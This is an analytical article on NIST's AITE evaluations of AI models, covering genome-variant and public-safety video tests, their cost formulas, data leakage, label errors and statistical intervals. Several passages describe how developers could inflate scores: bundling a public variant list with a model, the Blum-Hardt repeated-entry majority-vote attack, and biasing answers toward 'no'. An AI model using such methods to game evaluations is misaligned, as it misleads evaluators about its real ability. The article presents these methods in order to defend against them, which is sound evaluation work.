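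The consortium has since changed its method. Researchers can join the reads into complete chromosomes, called an **assembly**, and compare those with the reference instead of aligning the reads to it. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) did this for both copies of HG002's genome in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*. They found no sign of error in 99.4% of the assembly and estimate that about one letter in eight million is wrong. A draft variant list based on this assembly has replaced the older one for HG002, according to DNAnexus' *Genome in a Bottle (GIAB)*.

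### The task and its labels

In each of the 10,000 trials, a model receives one image of aligned sequencing data and a text describing the variants that the image supposedly shows. The model must decide whether all the described variants are correct. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation Test Specification Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) does not include a sample prompt. It also does not specify how many variants each text describes, how many texts contain an error, or whether real software produced the errors or NIST inserted them.

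The length of the lists matters because one wrong variant makes the whole list incorrect. Suppose a model judges single variants correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will accept a correct list of five variants with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and wrongly reject it 23% of the time. If one of the five is wrong, the model accepts the list only if it misses that error and approves the other four, which happens 4% of the time. Even a model that is accurate on single variants will therefore reject many correct lists when the lists are long.

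NIST's question, as worded, covers only the variants on the list, so leaving out a real variant would not make a list incorrect. Such omissions are common. Wagner and colleagues found that a standard set of calls from short reads had missed 16,615 single-letter variants, 15,220 of them in repetitive or otherwise hard-to-place regions.

NIST chose difficult regions, explaining that huge stretches of the genome have no variants. A random sample would consist mostly of uninformative images, and software already handles the easy variants. Because the regions are difficult, the score does not estimate a model's error rate across a whole genome, where most variants are easier.

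The labels come from what NIST calls a "highly accurate assembly from multiple sequencing technologies", confirmed by experts. NIST says previous work validated the approach and an expert spot-checked the new data. It doesn't say how many trials the expert checked or how many labels were wrong.

An assembly can use evidence that the image does not show. If the assembly relied on long reads and the image shows only short ones, nobody could answer some questions from the image alone, so even a perfect reader would not reach a score of 0. Chapman and colleagues gave people more than a dozen images per variant, from several technologies, while AITE gives a model only one. A score for human experts on AITE's images would show how low a score can realistically go, but NIST has not published one.

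### The average of two error rates

In this test, a miss means accepting a list that contains an error, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one. The score is the plain average of the two rates:

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 lists contain an error and 6,000 do not. A model accepts 1,000 of the faulty lists and rejects 900 of the correct ones. Its miss rate is 1,000 / 4,000 = 25%, its false alarm rate is 900 / 6,000 = 15%, and its score is 0.20.

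| Way of answering | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example | 25% | 15% | 0.20 |
| Always "all correct" | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Always "some incorrect" | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Giving the same answer for every list scores exactly 0.5, regardless of how many lists contain an error. The score weights the miss rate and the false alarm rate equally, but individual mistakes can have different weights. In the example, each miss adds 1.5 times as much to the score as each false alarm, because fewer lists contain an error than don't.

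### Worse than a constant answer

NIST reports that Example Model 1 scored 0.5606, with a 95% interval from 0.5492 to 0.5721. Lower scores are better, and the model did worse than one that gives the same answer every time. Reversing all its answers would swap its right and wrong answers, for a score of 1 − 0.5606 = 0.4394.

The interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.006, so the score is about ten standard errors above 0.5, too far for chance to explain. The model's answers were weakly related to the correct ones, but in the wrong direction.

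NIST does not publish the miss and false alarm rates separately, and many combinations would give the same score. The width of the interval narrows them down a little. If half the lists contained an error and the model did equally badly on correct and faulty lists, the interval would run from about 0.551 to 0.570. The published interval is wider, which suggests that either correct or faulty lists make up at most about a quarter of the total, though NIST could also have widened it by resampling whole regions instead of single trials. If 24% of the lists were faulty, a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 56% each would fit. If 10% were faulty, a miss rate of 87% and a false alarm rate of 25% would fit just as well. The first model would misjudge both kinds of list slightly more often than not, while the second would accept most faulty lists as correct.

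There are several possible causes:

- **Misleading images.** In difficult regions, the reads themselves can point to the wrong answer. Wagner and colleagues mention 20 errors in an older list for HG002, 12 of which arose because software had placed short reads from only one of the two copies of the genome. If AITE's faulty lists contain errors of this kind, the image will seem to support them, and a model that takes it at face value will accept wrong variants and reject right ones.
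- **A misleading cue.** The model may have rejected lists because they were long or because the image looked messy. This would push the score above 0.5 only if correct lists had these features more often than faulty ones.
- **A misunderstood answer format.** The model or the scoring program may have confused "all correct" with "some incorrect". Even then, the model was not good at the task, since with its answers the right way round it would still have scored only 0.44.

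The first explanation best fits NIST's choice of regions, but only the separate error rates and some sample answers could confirm it. Kukuljan, Dasdelen and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of competence*, found that vision language models gave confident but inaccurate explanations of images of cells, and Example Model 1 may be just as unreliable with images of reads. But that alone would not explain its score, because a model that cannot read the images at all should score close to 0.5.

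NIST has no scores for newer models, but these models also have trouble with a broader set of genetics tasks. LatchBio's *VariantBench* has 118 tasks in finding and interpreting variants, and the leading agents, based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.1% of them. Those agents had to carry out analyses, so the result does not predict how well the same models would judge a picture.

### A hidden test and a public genome

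NIST created the images in April 2026 but has not released them or named the genome they show. It is most likely HG002, because Zook is a senior member of the team that assembled that genome and the description of the labels closely fits the assembly. The claim that previous work validated the approach is also consistent with HG002. *Q100 Variant Benchmarkset External Evaluation* (Olson, 2024) asked outside experts to check the new HG002 variant list by hand, and *No GIAB call today* (Zook, 2025) reported that the evaluation was nearly finished by June 2025. Another candidate is HG008, a cancer cell line. In May, *New GIAB preprint about HG008 assembly and new benchmarks* (Zook, 2026) announced variant lists based on a complete assembly of its genome.

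In either case, much of the source material would be public, because Genome in a Bottle releases its variant lists and most of its sequencing data. The images meet NIST's secrecy condition for outside data providers, but the underlying genome data may not.

A model could then know many of the answers without having seen a single test image. A prompt has to identify the variants, probably by position, so a model that had memorized HG002's list could check each variant against it and ignore the image. A general model is unlikely to have learned nearly four million entries by accident, but a dishonest developer could submit the list in a file with the model, and cutting off internet access would not prevent this.

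A developer could also train openly on the same genome. Anyone can download the public reads, make images of them in a genome browser and label the images from the public list. If NIST used the same reads, some of these images would be close copies of the hidden ones. If it sequenced the DNA again, the reads would differ but the correct labels would stay the same. A model trained this way might learn to judge variants in general or only those in HG002, and its AITE score would not show which.

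Genome in a Bottle has faced this problem before. In 2016, when it ran its first contest with the US Food and Drug Administration, no one outside the consortium had the answers for HG002. There was no clear evidence that methods were tuned too closely to HG001, whose answers were public. By 2020, answers for HG002 were also public, so the consortium ranked entries on HG002's parents and withheld the new answers for them until that year's contest ended.

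Olson and colleagues divided each entry's error rate on the parents by its error rate on the son. A ratio above 1 means the entry did better on the son's genome, for which the answers were public. Most entries using short reads had a ratio close to 1, with a median of 1.06. The ratio was generally higher for machine learning methods that used long reads, including the best entries in the contest. This is a warning sign but not proof, because the sequencing data and the variant lists also differed among the three people. The parents' answers were not fully hidden, because their son inherited his variants from them and older lists for the easier regions were already public.

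There is no sign that Example Model 1 benefited from public answers, since it did worse than giving the same answer every time would have. A good score from a later model would be harder to interpret. NIST could check it by rerunning the model with the same prompts but no images. If the prompts don't give away the answers, a model with no information about the genome should score about 0.5, and a much lower score would mean that the model didn't need the images.

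An unreleased genome would remove the problem, but building a label source of this quality takes a lot of work. Hansen and colleagues spent 20 months and made 38,037 small corrections to get from the first public version of HG002's assembly to the one they now use.

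## The public safety event test

Many cities have more cameras than people to watch them, so AITE's public safety test measures how well a model could pick out footage of emergencies for a dispatcher to review. Its score is harder to interpret than those of the other two AITE tests, partly because NIST weights a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency.

### Three frames and one question

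In each trial, the model receives three video frames in chronological order and a fixed prompt. It must say whether the frames provide evidence of a public safety event, answering yes or no. If there is an event, the frames come from its start, middle and end. The dataset, called Gumby, has 3,000 three-frame sets, or 9,000 images, and takes up about 9 gigabytes.

Human annotators labeled the videos after watching them, so they had more information than the models do. Three stills taken from a distance may not show whether a man on the ground collapsed or lay down.

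The specification does not define a public safety event or list the kinds that Gumby contains. A house fire clearly qualifies, but a minor collision in a parking lot may not. Unless the prompt explains which events count, a model could recognize everything in the frames and still give the wrong answer.

The choice of frames makes the task easier than watching a live camera, because somebody has already found the event and marked where it begins and ends. It also prevents the test from rewarding early detection, because the event is over by the time the third frame exists.

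### Where the videos may come from

NIST does not say who filmed the videos or where. It dates the data to April 2026, but that could be when its staff selected frames from older footage. NIST has worked with scripted video for years. Jim Golden, the champion of this test, co-wrote *2020 Sequestered Data Evaluation for Known Activities in Extended Video* (Godil, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which summarizes an ActEV test on hidden footage. At least two older collections partly fit the description of Gumby.

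MEVA supplied video for ActEV. According to *MEVA* (2020), about 100 actors performed scripted scenes over three weeks at a closed site, while 38 ordinary and thermal cameras recorded more than 9,300 hours of video. MEVA's makers annotated 144 hours and held back 122 hours of those annotations for NIST's tests, so much of the material has stayed hidden. But ActEV looked for activities such as opening a car trunk, and footage of that kind would give a public safety test many harmless scenes and few emergencies.

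The other is ASAPS (Automated Streams Analysis for Public Safety), which NIST created for an emergency detection competition. VentureBeat reported in 2020 that 150 people, including 19 stunt actors, had staged emergencies at a military training center in Indiana in front of about 30 cameras. The events included assaults, medical emergencies and burning buildings, which match AITE's task much better. But NIST gives the dataset to researchers who request access and sign an agreement. If Gumby's frames came from ASAPS, some developers could already have the videos.

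NIST has not linked Gumby to either collection, and it may have commissioned new footage.

### What scripted scenes leave out

Real footage is hard to get. In 2016, NIST began work on a testbed for software that analyzes video from public safety cameras, and Route Fifty's *NIST tackles video analytics for public safety* describes the NIST team's difficulty finding data. The videos could not show identifiable faces. Houston and Baltimore were willing to take part, but both had more urgent things to do, and the team ended up testing its system on passing traffic. Using actors avoids these problems because they can consent to being recorded. A script also makes labeling easier because annotators can find out what was supposed to happen.

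Real footage is possible to get, though. NIST's *Imagery Dataset for Public Safety* describes an agency-funded project in which New Jersey's homeland security office and MIT Lincoln Laboratory collected operational images.

A script includes only the emergencies its writers thought of. The shortage of harmless scenes is probably a bigger problem. Over a year, a city's cameras record barbecue smoke, fireworks, film crews, street dancers and children pretending to fight, any of which could set off a false alarm. A few days of filming will capture little of this, and Gumby's score depends almost entirely on false alarms.

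Gumby also has no time pressure. John Garofolo, who helped create ASAPS, complained to VentureBeat that other challenges let systems "look at everything before they make a decision". In ASAPS, teams lost points for reporting an emergency wrongly and scored lower than their rivals if they reported one much later. AITE's model receives all three frames before it answers, and NIST does not score its speed.

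### How the cost function works

The score combines the miss rate, P_miss, with the false alarm rate, P_FA. The genome test takes a plain average of the two, but here NIST weights them using a penalty of 1 for a miss, a penalty of 20 for a false alarm, and an event rate of 1%.

The first step is to compute the average cost per set:

C = 1 × 0.01 × P_miss + 20 × 0.99 × P_FA = 0.01 × P_miss + 19.8 × P_FA

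Next comes the cost of ignoring the images. A model that always answers "no" misses every event and raises no false alarms, so it costs 0.01. One that always answers "yes" costs 19.8. NIST takes the lower of the two, 0.01, and divides C by it:

Score = P_miss + 1,980 × P_FA

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores 1. The score has almost no upper limit.

| Way of answering | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Score |
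|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Catches most events, with some false alarms | 10% | 1% | 19.9 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 990.5 |
| Always "yes" | 0% | 100% | 1,980 |

The second row describes a model that many dispatch centers would want. Suppose a city's cameras produce 10,000 clips in a day, and 100 of them show an event. The model catches 90 of the events and raises 99 false alarms. A dispatcher who reviewed those 189 clips would find 90% of the events without watching the other 9,811 clips. But under NIST's weights, the 10 misses add 10 to the model's penalty and the 99 false alarms add 1,980, for a total of 1,990. Switching the model off would bring a penalty of only 100, for the 100 missed events.

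### An alarm needs 95% certainty

The weights also determine how sure a model should be before it answers "yes". Suppose it thinks there is an event with probability p. Answering "yes" costs 20 × (1 − p) on average, because the alarm may be false, and answering "no" costs p. "Yes" is the cheaper answer only if

p > 20 × (1 − p), which means p > 20/21, or about 95.2%

A model that is 90% sure a building is on fire should therefore answer "no", because the average penalty is 0.9 for "no" and 2 for "yes".

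The question in the specification would lead to a different answer, because it asks whether there is evidence of an event, and most people would consider a 50% chance of a fire enough evidence. NIST does not publish the exact prompt, so it is unclear whether models are told the costs. If they are not, the score partly measures how reluctant a model is to say "yes". A developer who has read the specification could train a model to answer "no" when in doubt, which would improve the score without making the model better at recognizing emergencies.

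NIST avoided this problem in its evaluations of speaker recognition, software that decides whether a given person is speaking in a recording. In its evaluation plan, NIST (2024) asked each system for a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the recording is if the person is speaking with how probable it is if they are not. NIST then applied the threshold itself. With AITE's weights, that threshold would be 1,980. If events have prior odds of 1 to 99, a likelihood ratio of 1,980 raises the odds to 20 to 1, which is the same 95% probability.

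### Checking the published score

NIST gives Example Model 1 a score of 0.0688, with a 95% interval from 0.0309 to 0.104. Lower is better, and always answering "no" scores 1, so the model seems to do far better than a constant answer on this test. It did worse than a constant answer on the other two tests.

If NIST used the formula in its specification, Example Model 1 raised no false alarms and missed 6.9% of the events. Under that formula, each false alarm raises the score by 1,980 divided by the number of sets without an event. There are at most 3,000 such sets, so a single false alarm would add at least 0.66, almost ten times the model's whole score.

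The interval is consistent with this. Its width is about right if Gumby had about 190 sets with an event and the model missed 13 of them. Events would then make up about 6% of the test, not 1%. That would not contradict the specification, because in NIST's speaker evaluations the assumed probability described the intended use, not the test data.

The result would still be remarkable, because an open model from fall 2025 would have caught 93% of the events in footage shot mostly from a distance, without one mistake on about 2,800 other sets. This could happen if the staged emergencies are conspicuous and the other sets show quiet streets. NIST may also have computed the number differently, either by leaving out the division by 0.01 or by giving misses the higher weight.

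| Calculation | Formula | What 0.0688 would mean | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | P_miss + 1,980 × P_FA | 6.9% misses and no false alarms | 1 |
| Without the division | 0.01 × P_miss + 19.8 × P_FA | 0.30% to 0.35% false alarms, any miss rate | 0.01 |
| Costs reversed | P_miss + 4.95 × P_FA | At most 6.9% misses and 1.4% false alarms | 1 |
| Costs reversed, without the division | 0.2 × P_miss + 0.99 × P_FA | At most 34% misses and 6.9% false alarms | 0.2 |

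Without the division, the result would be poor instead of excellent. If nearly all the sets have no event, the model would have raised nine or ten false alarms, and its cost would be almost seven times that of always answering "no". The interval does not rule this out, since nine or ten false alarms would give a range from about 0.03 to 0.11.

The specification may have the two costs reversed. After setting the cost of a miss at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 20, NIST writes, "However, there are many more instances of there being no public safety event". The "however" would make sense if the cost of a miss were 20, because the rarity of events would offset that high cost. With the cost of a false alarm at 20, the rarity of events gives false alarms even more weight, so there is no contrast. But the specification's table of parameters gives the same values, and NIST's explanation of the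 two costs does not indicate which should be higher.

The results page gives neither the formula NIST used nor the two error rates, so nobody outside NIST can tell which row of the table is right. NIST could resolve this by publishing the error rates.

### Too few trials for the weights

Even if NIST followed the specification exactly, 3,000 sets are too few for a score that depends heavily on rare errors. Two false alarms add at least 1.32 to the score, which makes any model worse than one that always answers "no". If Gumby has about 190 sets with an event, one false alarm adds more to the score than 130 misses, and a model should answer "yes" only when it assigns an event a probability above 99% to do well on this dataset.

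The printed interval does not reflect this uncertainty. If none of the 3,000 trials is a false alarm, none of the bootstrap resamples will contain one either. But a model with a true false alarm rate of 0.1% has about a 6% chance of producing no false alarms on 2,800 sets, and on a much larger test, that rate would add almost 2 to its score. So a run on Gumby without false alarms does not establish that a model would beat the constant answer in the long run. NIST would need tens of thousands of harmless scenes for that.

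### A formula from speaker recognition

The cost function is much older than AITE. NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996 and was already using the function in its plan for 1999. Przybocki, Martin and Le explain in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles* that dividing the cost this way makes the score more intuitive, because a system that cannot tell speakers apart scores 1. Mark Przybocki is now chief of the division that runs AITE.

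AITE's specification retains wording from NIST's speaker recognition evaluations, where the formula came from. It describes the constant answers as always accepting or rejecting "the segment individual(s) as matching the target individual", although the test does not ask models to identify anyone. The same words appear in NIST's 2021 and 2024 speaker recognition plans. The specification also switches partway through from the probability of an "event" to that of a "target".

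The weights, however, are new.

| Evaluation | Miss cost | False alarm cost | Assumed share of targets | Factor on false alarm rate | "Yes" pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers, 1999 and 2006 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.1% |
| Speakers, 2010 (core test) | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| Speakers, 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1% and 5% | 99 and 19 | 50% |
| Speakers, 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1% and 0.5% | 99 and 199 | 50% |
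| AITE public safety, 2026 | 1 | 20 | 1% | 1,980 | 95.2% |

None of the speaker evaluations in the table penalized a false alarm more than a miss. The high factors came only from the assumption that targets were rare.

NIST's older tests on surveillance video also treated misses as worse than false alarms. From 2008, its TRECVID workshops on video research included an event detection task. *The TRECVid 2008 Event Detection Evaluation*, by Rose, Fiscus and colleagues, describes the events as ones that might interest a surveillance operator. TRECVID's *Surveillance Event Detection* (2012) gives a miss a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1. That test counted false alarms per hour and assumed 20 events an hour, so each false alarm per hour added only 1 / (10 × 20) = 0.005 to the score. A system that missed half the events and raised one false alarm an hour scored 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505.

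These choices can affect what developers build. When NIST weighted false alarms more heavily in 2010, many systems raised fewer of them, according to *Report on performance results in the NIST 2010 speaker recognition evaluation* (Greenberg, Martin and colleagues, 2011).

### Is a false alarm worse than a missed emergency?

NIST says it counts false alarms because each one makes a dispatcher review images for nothing. Baltimore's CitiWatch network had 700 cameras when Garofolo visited it in 2014. If a model checked each camera once a minute, it would make about a million decisions a day, and a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would produce about 1,000 needless reviews a day. Dispatchers might start to ignore the alarms, including the real ones.

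A missed event may also do less harm than it seems to, because people can report emergencies themselves. Witnesses to a house fire, for example, usually call for help. A false alarm wastes time and can also be dangerous, since any contact with the police can turn deadly, as VentureBeat's article warns. In NIST's scenario, though, the dispatcher looks at the images first and can dismiss a false alarm before sending anyone.

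The formula already accounts for the rarity of events, which is a problem for the argument from wasted time. If misses and false alarms were weighted equally, the assumed event rate of 1% would by itself multiply the false alarm rate by 99. The extra factor of 20 means that one false alarm counts as much as 20 misses. If a dispatcher needs 20 seconds to review the three frames from a false alarm, a missed emergency counts as much as one second of the dispatcher's time.

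That is hard to reconcile with NIST's own account of the stakes. The specification opens with a warning that people can die when the response is slow, and NIST's *Automated Streams Analysis for Public Safety Challenge* says that "literally every second counts". Garofolo created ASAPS because of footage he saw in Baltimore. It showed a woman falling into the harbor, where she drowned because nobody had noticed her on camera in time.

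The choice of weights can determine whether a model scores better or worse than no model. The model that caught 90 of 100 events and raised 99 false alarms scores 19.9 under AITE's weights and about 1.09 if misses and false alarms count equally, both worse than no model. It scores 0.20 with the old speaker recognition weights and 0.15 with AITE's weights for misses and false alarms swapped, both much better than no model. The older weights seem closer to what a dispatch center would want, since they make alarms worthwhile if at least one in 11 is real.

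NIST does not have to choose a single set of weights. NIST (2010) planned to score the core speaker test with both the old and the new weights, so that people could compare the results with earlier years. If NIST published the miss and false alarm rates for AITE, each city could apply its own weights.

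## What a score on hidden data can and cannot show

Publishing the error rates would make the public safety score easier to use, but AITE's three tests share other limits that better reporting would only partly remove. Hidden data prevent a model from memorizing the questions, but developers can still adapt their models to the scores, and outsiders cannot check the labels. The printed intervals leave out some sources of error, and a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

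### What repeated entries reveal

Suppose 100 people enter a yes/no test with models that guess at random. Each model should get 50% right, but some will do better by luck. With 641 trials, the size of the quantum dot test, the standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy is 0.5/√641, or about 2 percentage points. The best of 100 guessers will typically score 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 55%. With 10,000 trials, the size of the genome test, the best guesser will typically beat 50% by only about 1.3 points.

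A developer who makes all 100 entries can gain more by combining them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack in which the developer submits random answers many times, keeps the entries that scored at least 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each of these entries agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

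| Random entries | Trials | Gain of the best single entry | Gain of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 641 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 641 | 6.4 points | 26 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.6 points | 7 points |

On new questions, the combined entry would get 50% right, like any other guesser.

The attack could work on AITE even though developers never see the images. Each entry could be a program that answers "yes" or "no" for each image file by an arbitrary rule, and the final entry would use the rules that happened to score well. But the attack would be hard to hide, because NIST publishes every result with the organization's name, and readers would notice hundreds of scores near chance from one company.

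Honest developers are more likely to cause a milder form of the problem. They try a change, keep it if the score improves, and build the next version on top of it. Some of those changes raise the score only by luck, a problem called **adaptive overfitting**. Statisticians can easily correct for testing 100 models that were all fixed in advance, but the usual corrections fail when each model depends on the scores of earlier ones (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*).

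NIST's road map and FAQs for AITE set no limit on how often a developer may enter. The participation agreement may contain one, and the queue will slow all developers while capacity is short. In its face recognition tests, NIST accepts one entry from a developer every four months, so a developer would need 33 years to make 100 entries. A similar rule would be the simplest protection for AITE.

NIST publishes its scores to four decimal places, and rounding them would help only if it were much coarser. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack works as long as the rounding error is at most 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. For the genome test, that limit is 0.01.

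### Leaderboards that give less away

Researchers have also designed ways to reuse the same hidden data for many entries. Dwork and colleagues propose a **reusable holdout** (a "holdout" is test data kept out of training). The developer has training data from the same source as the hidden data and wants to know whether a result on the training data is real. An algorithm computes the result on both sets. If the two results are close, the algorithm only confirms that they are. If they are far apart, it returns the result on the hidden data with random noise added.

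A developer learns very little about the hidden data from each confirmation, so they can ask for many. The number of questions they can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as their results don't fail the check too often. AITE could not yet use this method, because developers in AITE have no training data from the same source as the hidden data. NIST would first have to release a set of labeled examples for each test.

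Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm was made for leaderboards and needs no training data. It publishes a new score only if the entry beats the developer's previous best by some margin. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and a developer's best error rate so far is 0.30. If the next entry has an error rate of 0.28, the leaderboard shows 0.28. If it has an error rate of 0.295, the leaderboard stays at 0.30, and the developer learns only that any improvement was too small.

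This works because an error rate can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so the developer gets few informative answers however many entries they make. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can cause grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of hidden test examples. With the Ladder, the worst case grows only with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 would multiply the first quantity by 10 and the second by about 1.26.

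A leaderboard that hides small changes could get the ranking wrong. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its margin automatically, using 1,785 real entries from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. The rankings were very close to the originals, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant.

The Ladder is weaker against a developer with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that applies the margin to each place on the leaderboard instead of to each team.

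AITE has a more basic conflict with the Ladder because NIST has promised to post every result, which gives developers the feedback that the Ladder withholds. NIST could keep this promise and still limit the damage by copying Kaggle, which computes its running leaderboard on one part of the test data and the final ranking on another. For example, NIST could reserve a set of images for its yearly summary report.

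### How much overfitting happens in practice

The attack shows the worst case, and ordinary competitors seem to do far less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. Contestants could see their scores on the public part of the test data throughout, but saw those on the private part only at the end. If they had overfitted to the public part, their public scores should have been clearly better than their private ones.

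In 34 of the competitions, the score was the percentage of correct answers. Public and private scores agreed closely in all but one of these, whose organizers confirmed that the public and private parts of their data were not comparable. Even among the top 10% of entries, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point. One speech recognition competition drew 24,263 entries. Its public set had 3,171 recordings, which is about the number of trials in AITE's public safety test. The leading entries did slightly better on the private part than on the public part.

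A possible explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that a developer who uses the score only to check whether a new version is clearly better than the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule.

AITE should be safer than Kaggle in one respect, since Kaggle's contestants have the test inputs and lack only the labels. But two of the exceptions in the study are relevant to AITE. One competition had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 examples in total, all brain recordings from seven people. A test can have thousands of trials and still be small if they come from few sources, and the 10,000 genome images probably all show one person's DNA.

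A one-point difference in score could easily decide which of two leading models ranks first, but it would not change anyone's view of whether a model can read genome images at all.

### Labels that outsiders cannot check

Users of a public benchmark eventually find many of its mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photos. Mistakes can be much more common when answers are complicated, as in SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI audited.

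Nobody outside NIST can audit AITE this way, so readers depend on the checks NIST describes. Experts checked labels for the quantum dot and genome tests. For the public safety test, NIST reports no such check and does not say how often the annotators agreed.

The same rate of wrong labels would do very different damage in the genome and public safety tests. In the genome test, suppose that a share e of the labels is wrong, equally for correct and faulty lists, and that the model's own mistakes are unrelated to them. A model with a true score of s would then get

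observed score = e + (1 − 2e) × s

With 3% wrong labels, a perfect model would score 0.03 instead of 0, and a model with a true score of 0.10 would score 0.124. The ranking would stay the same, but it could change if the label errors followed a pattern, because a model that repeated the annotators' mistakes would score better than one that was right.

In the public safety test, wrong labels could make the score useless. If annotators overlooked an event, NIST would count a perfect model's correct report of it as a false alarm. If 1% of the sets labeled harmless actually contained an event, a perfect model would score 19.8 under the published formula, while a model that always answered "no" would score about 1.

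NIST could let outsiders check the labels without giving up the secrecy of the test:

- **Sample releases.** NIST could publish a few dozen trials with their prompts and labels and leave them out of the scoring. Readers would see what counts as a public safety event, though they could not estimate the error rate from so few.
- **Outside reviewers.** Experts from other organizations could inspect a random sample on NIST's computers and report what they found. If they checked 300 trials and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels were wrong. That would be enough for the genome test, but for public safety they should check every set labeled as harmless.
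- **Retired test sets.** When NIST replaces a dataset, it could publish the old one. Anyone could then look for errors and recalculate the old scores, if NIST also released the models' answers.

Retirement is the most thorough of these, but also the most expensive, because NIST would need new data each time. Staging another set of emergencies costs far more than making new pictures of DNA reads. A hospital that joined AITE to keep its scans private would probably never let NIST publish them.

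### What the printed intervals leave out

NIST's bootstrap resamples the trials, so its intervals show how much a score might change with another set of similar trials. AI 800-3, a statistical report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and AITE's laboratory, discusses what that uncertainty means. NIST's February 2026 summary of the report, *New Report*, distinguishes **benchmark accuracy**, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from **generalized accuracy**, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

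To see the difference, suppose that two models each get 80% of 400 questions right. Model A always gives the same answer to the same question, so it would get the same 320 right in every run. Model B has an 80% chance of being right on each question, so the ones it gets right change from run to run. A bootstrap of a single run would give both models the same 95% interval, 80% plus or minus 3.9 points. The actual uncertainty depends on what the tester wants to know:

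| Quantity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 400 questions, one run | No uncertainty | ±3.9 points |
| Accuracy on similar questions, one run | ±3.9 points | ±3.9 points |
| Accuracy on similar questions, ten runs of each | ±3.9 points | ±1.2 points |

The bootstrap interval in the second row is correct. It includes the random variation in Model B's answers but cannot separate it from differences between the questions. The tester therefore does not know whether to collect more questions or run the same ones again. More questions would help with both models, while repeated runs would help only with Model B. AITE's specifications do not mention repeated runs.

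NIST's summary shows the same contrast in real tests. It compares two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each set. On the table questions, the models answered each question more consistently, but their results varied more from question to question.

AI 800-3 recommends considering a **generalized linear mixed model** to separate the two kinds of variation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from the answers. The resulting intervals are often narrower, but they depend on more assumptions. The estimated difficulties can also help find labeling errors, since a question that even strong models usually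 get "wrong" may have a wrong label. With a few dozen models on its leaderboard, NIST could use these estimates to choose which AITE trials to recheck.

AI 800-3 also advises testers to state which kind of accuracy they are measuring and what they assume. The AITE specifications state neither, though the use of a bootstrap suggests that NIST intends to measure generalized accuracy.

Resampling the trials cannot show how much the prompt affects a score. A model might do much better with different wording, and NIST could check this by running several versions of the prompt and publishing the spread of scores. It could also check the effect of doubtful labels by scoring each model with and without the trials on which experts disagree.

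The intervals can also be too narrow if trials resemble one another. Suppose the 641 quantum dot patches came from 64 diagrams, about ten from each, and a model's scores on patches from the same diagram had a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average score would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as for independent patches, so the correct interval would be about 1.9 times as wide. NIST can allow for this by resampling whole diagrams, but it has not said publicly whether it does.

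When models are compared, the printed intervals can err in the other direction and overstate the uncertainty. Suppose two models have error rates of 20% and 19% on the same 10,000 trials. Their separate intervals, each plus or minus 0.8 points, overlap, so the difference looks like chance. But if the models disagree on only 300 trials and the better one is right on 200 of those, the interval for the one-point difference is only plus or minus 0.3 points. Blum and Hardt use paired comparisons like this because competing models tend to fail on the same items. Even with this method, when they compared the winner of the photo contest's public leaderboard with the next nine entries on the private data, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple comparisons.

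AI 800-2 is broader and covers the whole process of running an automated benchmark, from defining the objective and selecting benchmarks to running the evaluation, analyzing the results and reporting them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and asked for comments until the end of March. The draft deals with language models and AI agents, and its practices are voluntary.

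AITE's public safety test would have been better if NIST had first specified the decision the score was meant to support, such as whether a dispatch center should turn on a model. NIST could then have weighted misses and false alarms by their consequences for that decision.

### From one test to other tasks

An accurate score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Researchers call a test **valid** for a claim if its scores are good evidence for that claim. A low error on AITE's quantum dot images would be good evidence that a model can read diagrams like those in the test. It would be weaker evidence that the model can read diagrams from another laboratory's devices, and weaker still that it could tune a device.

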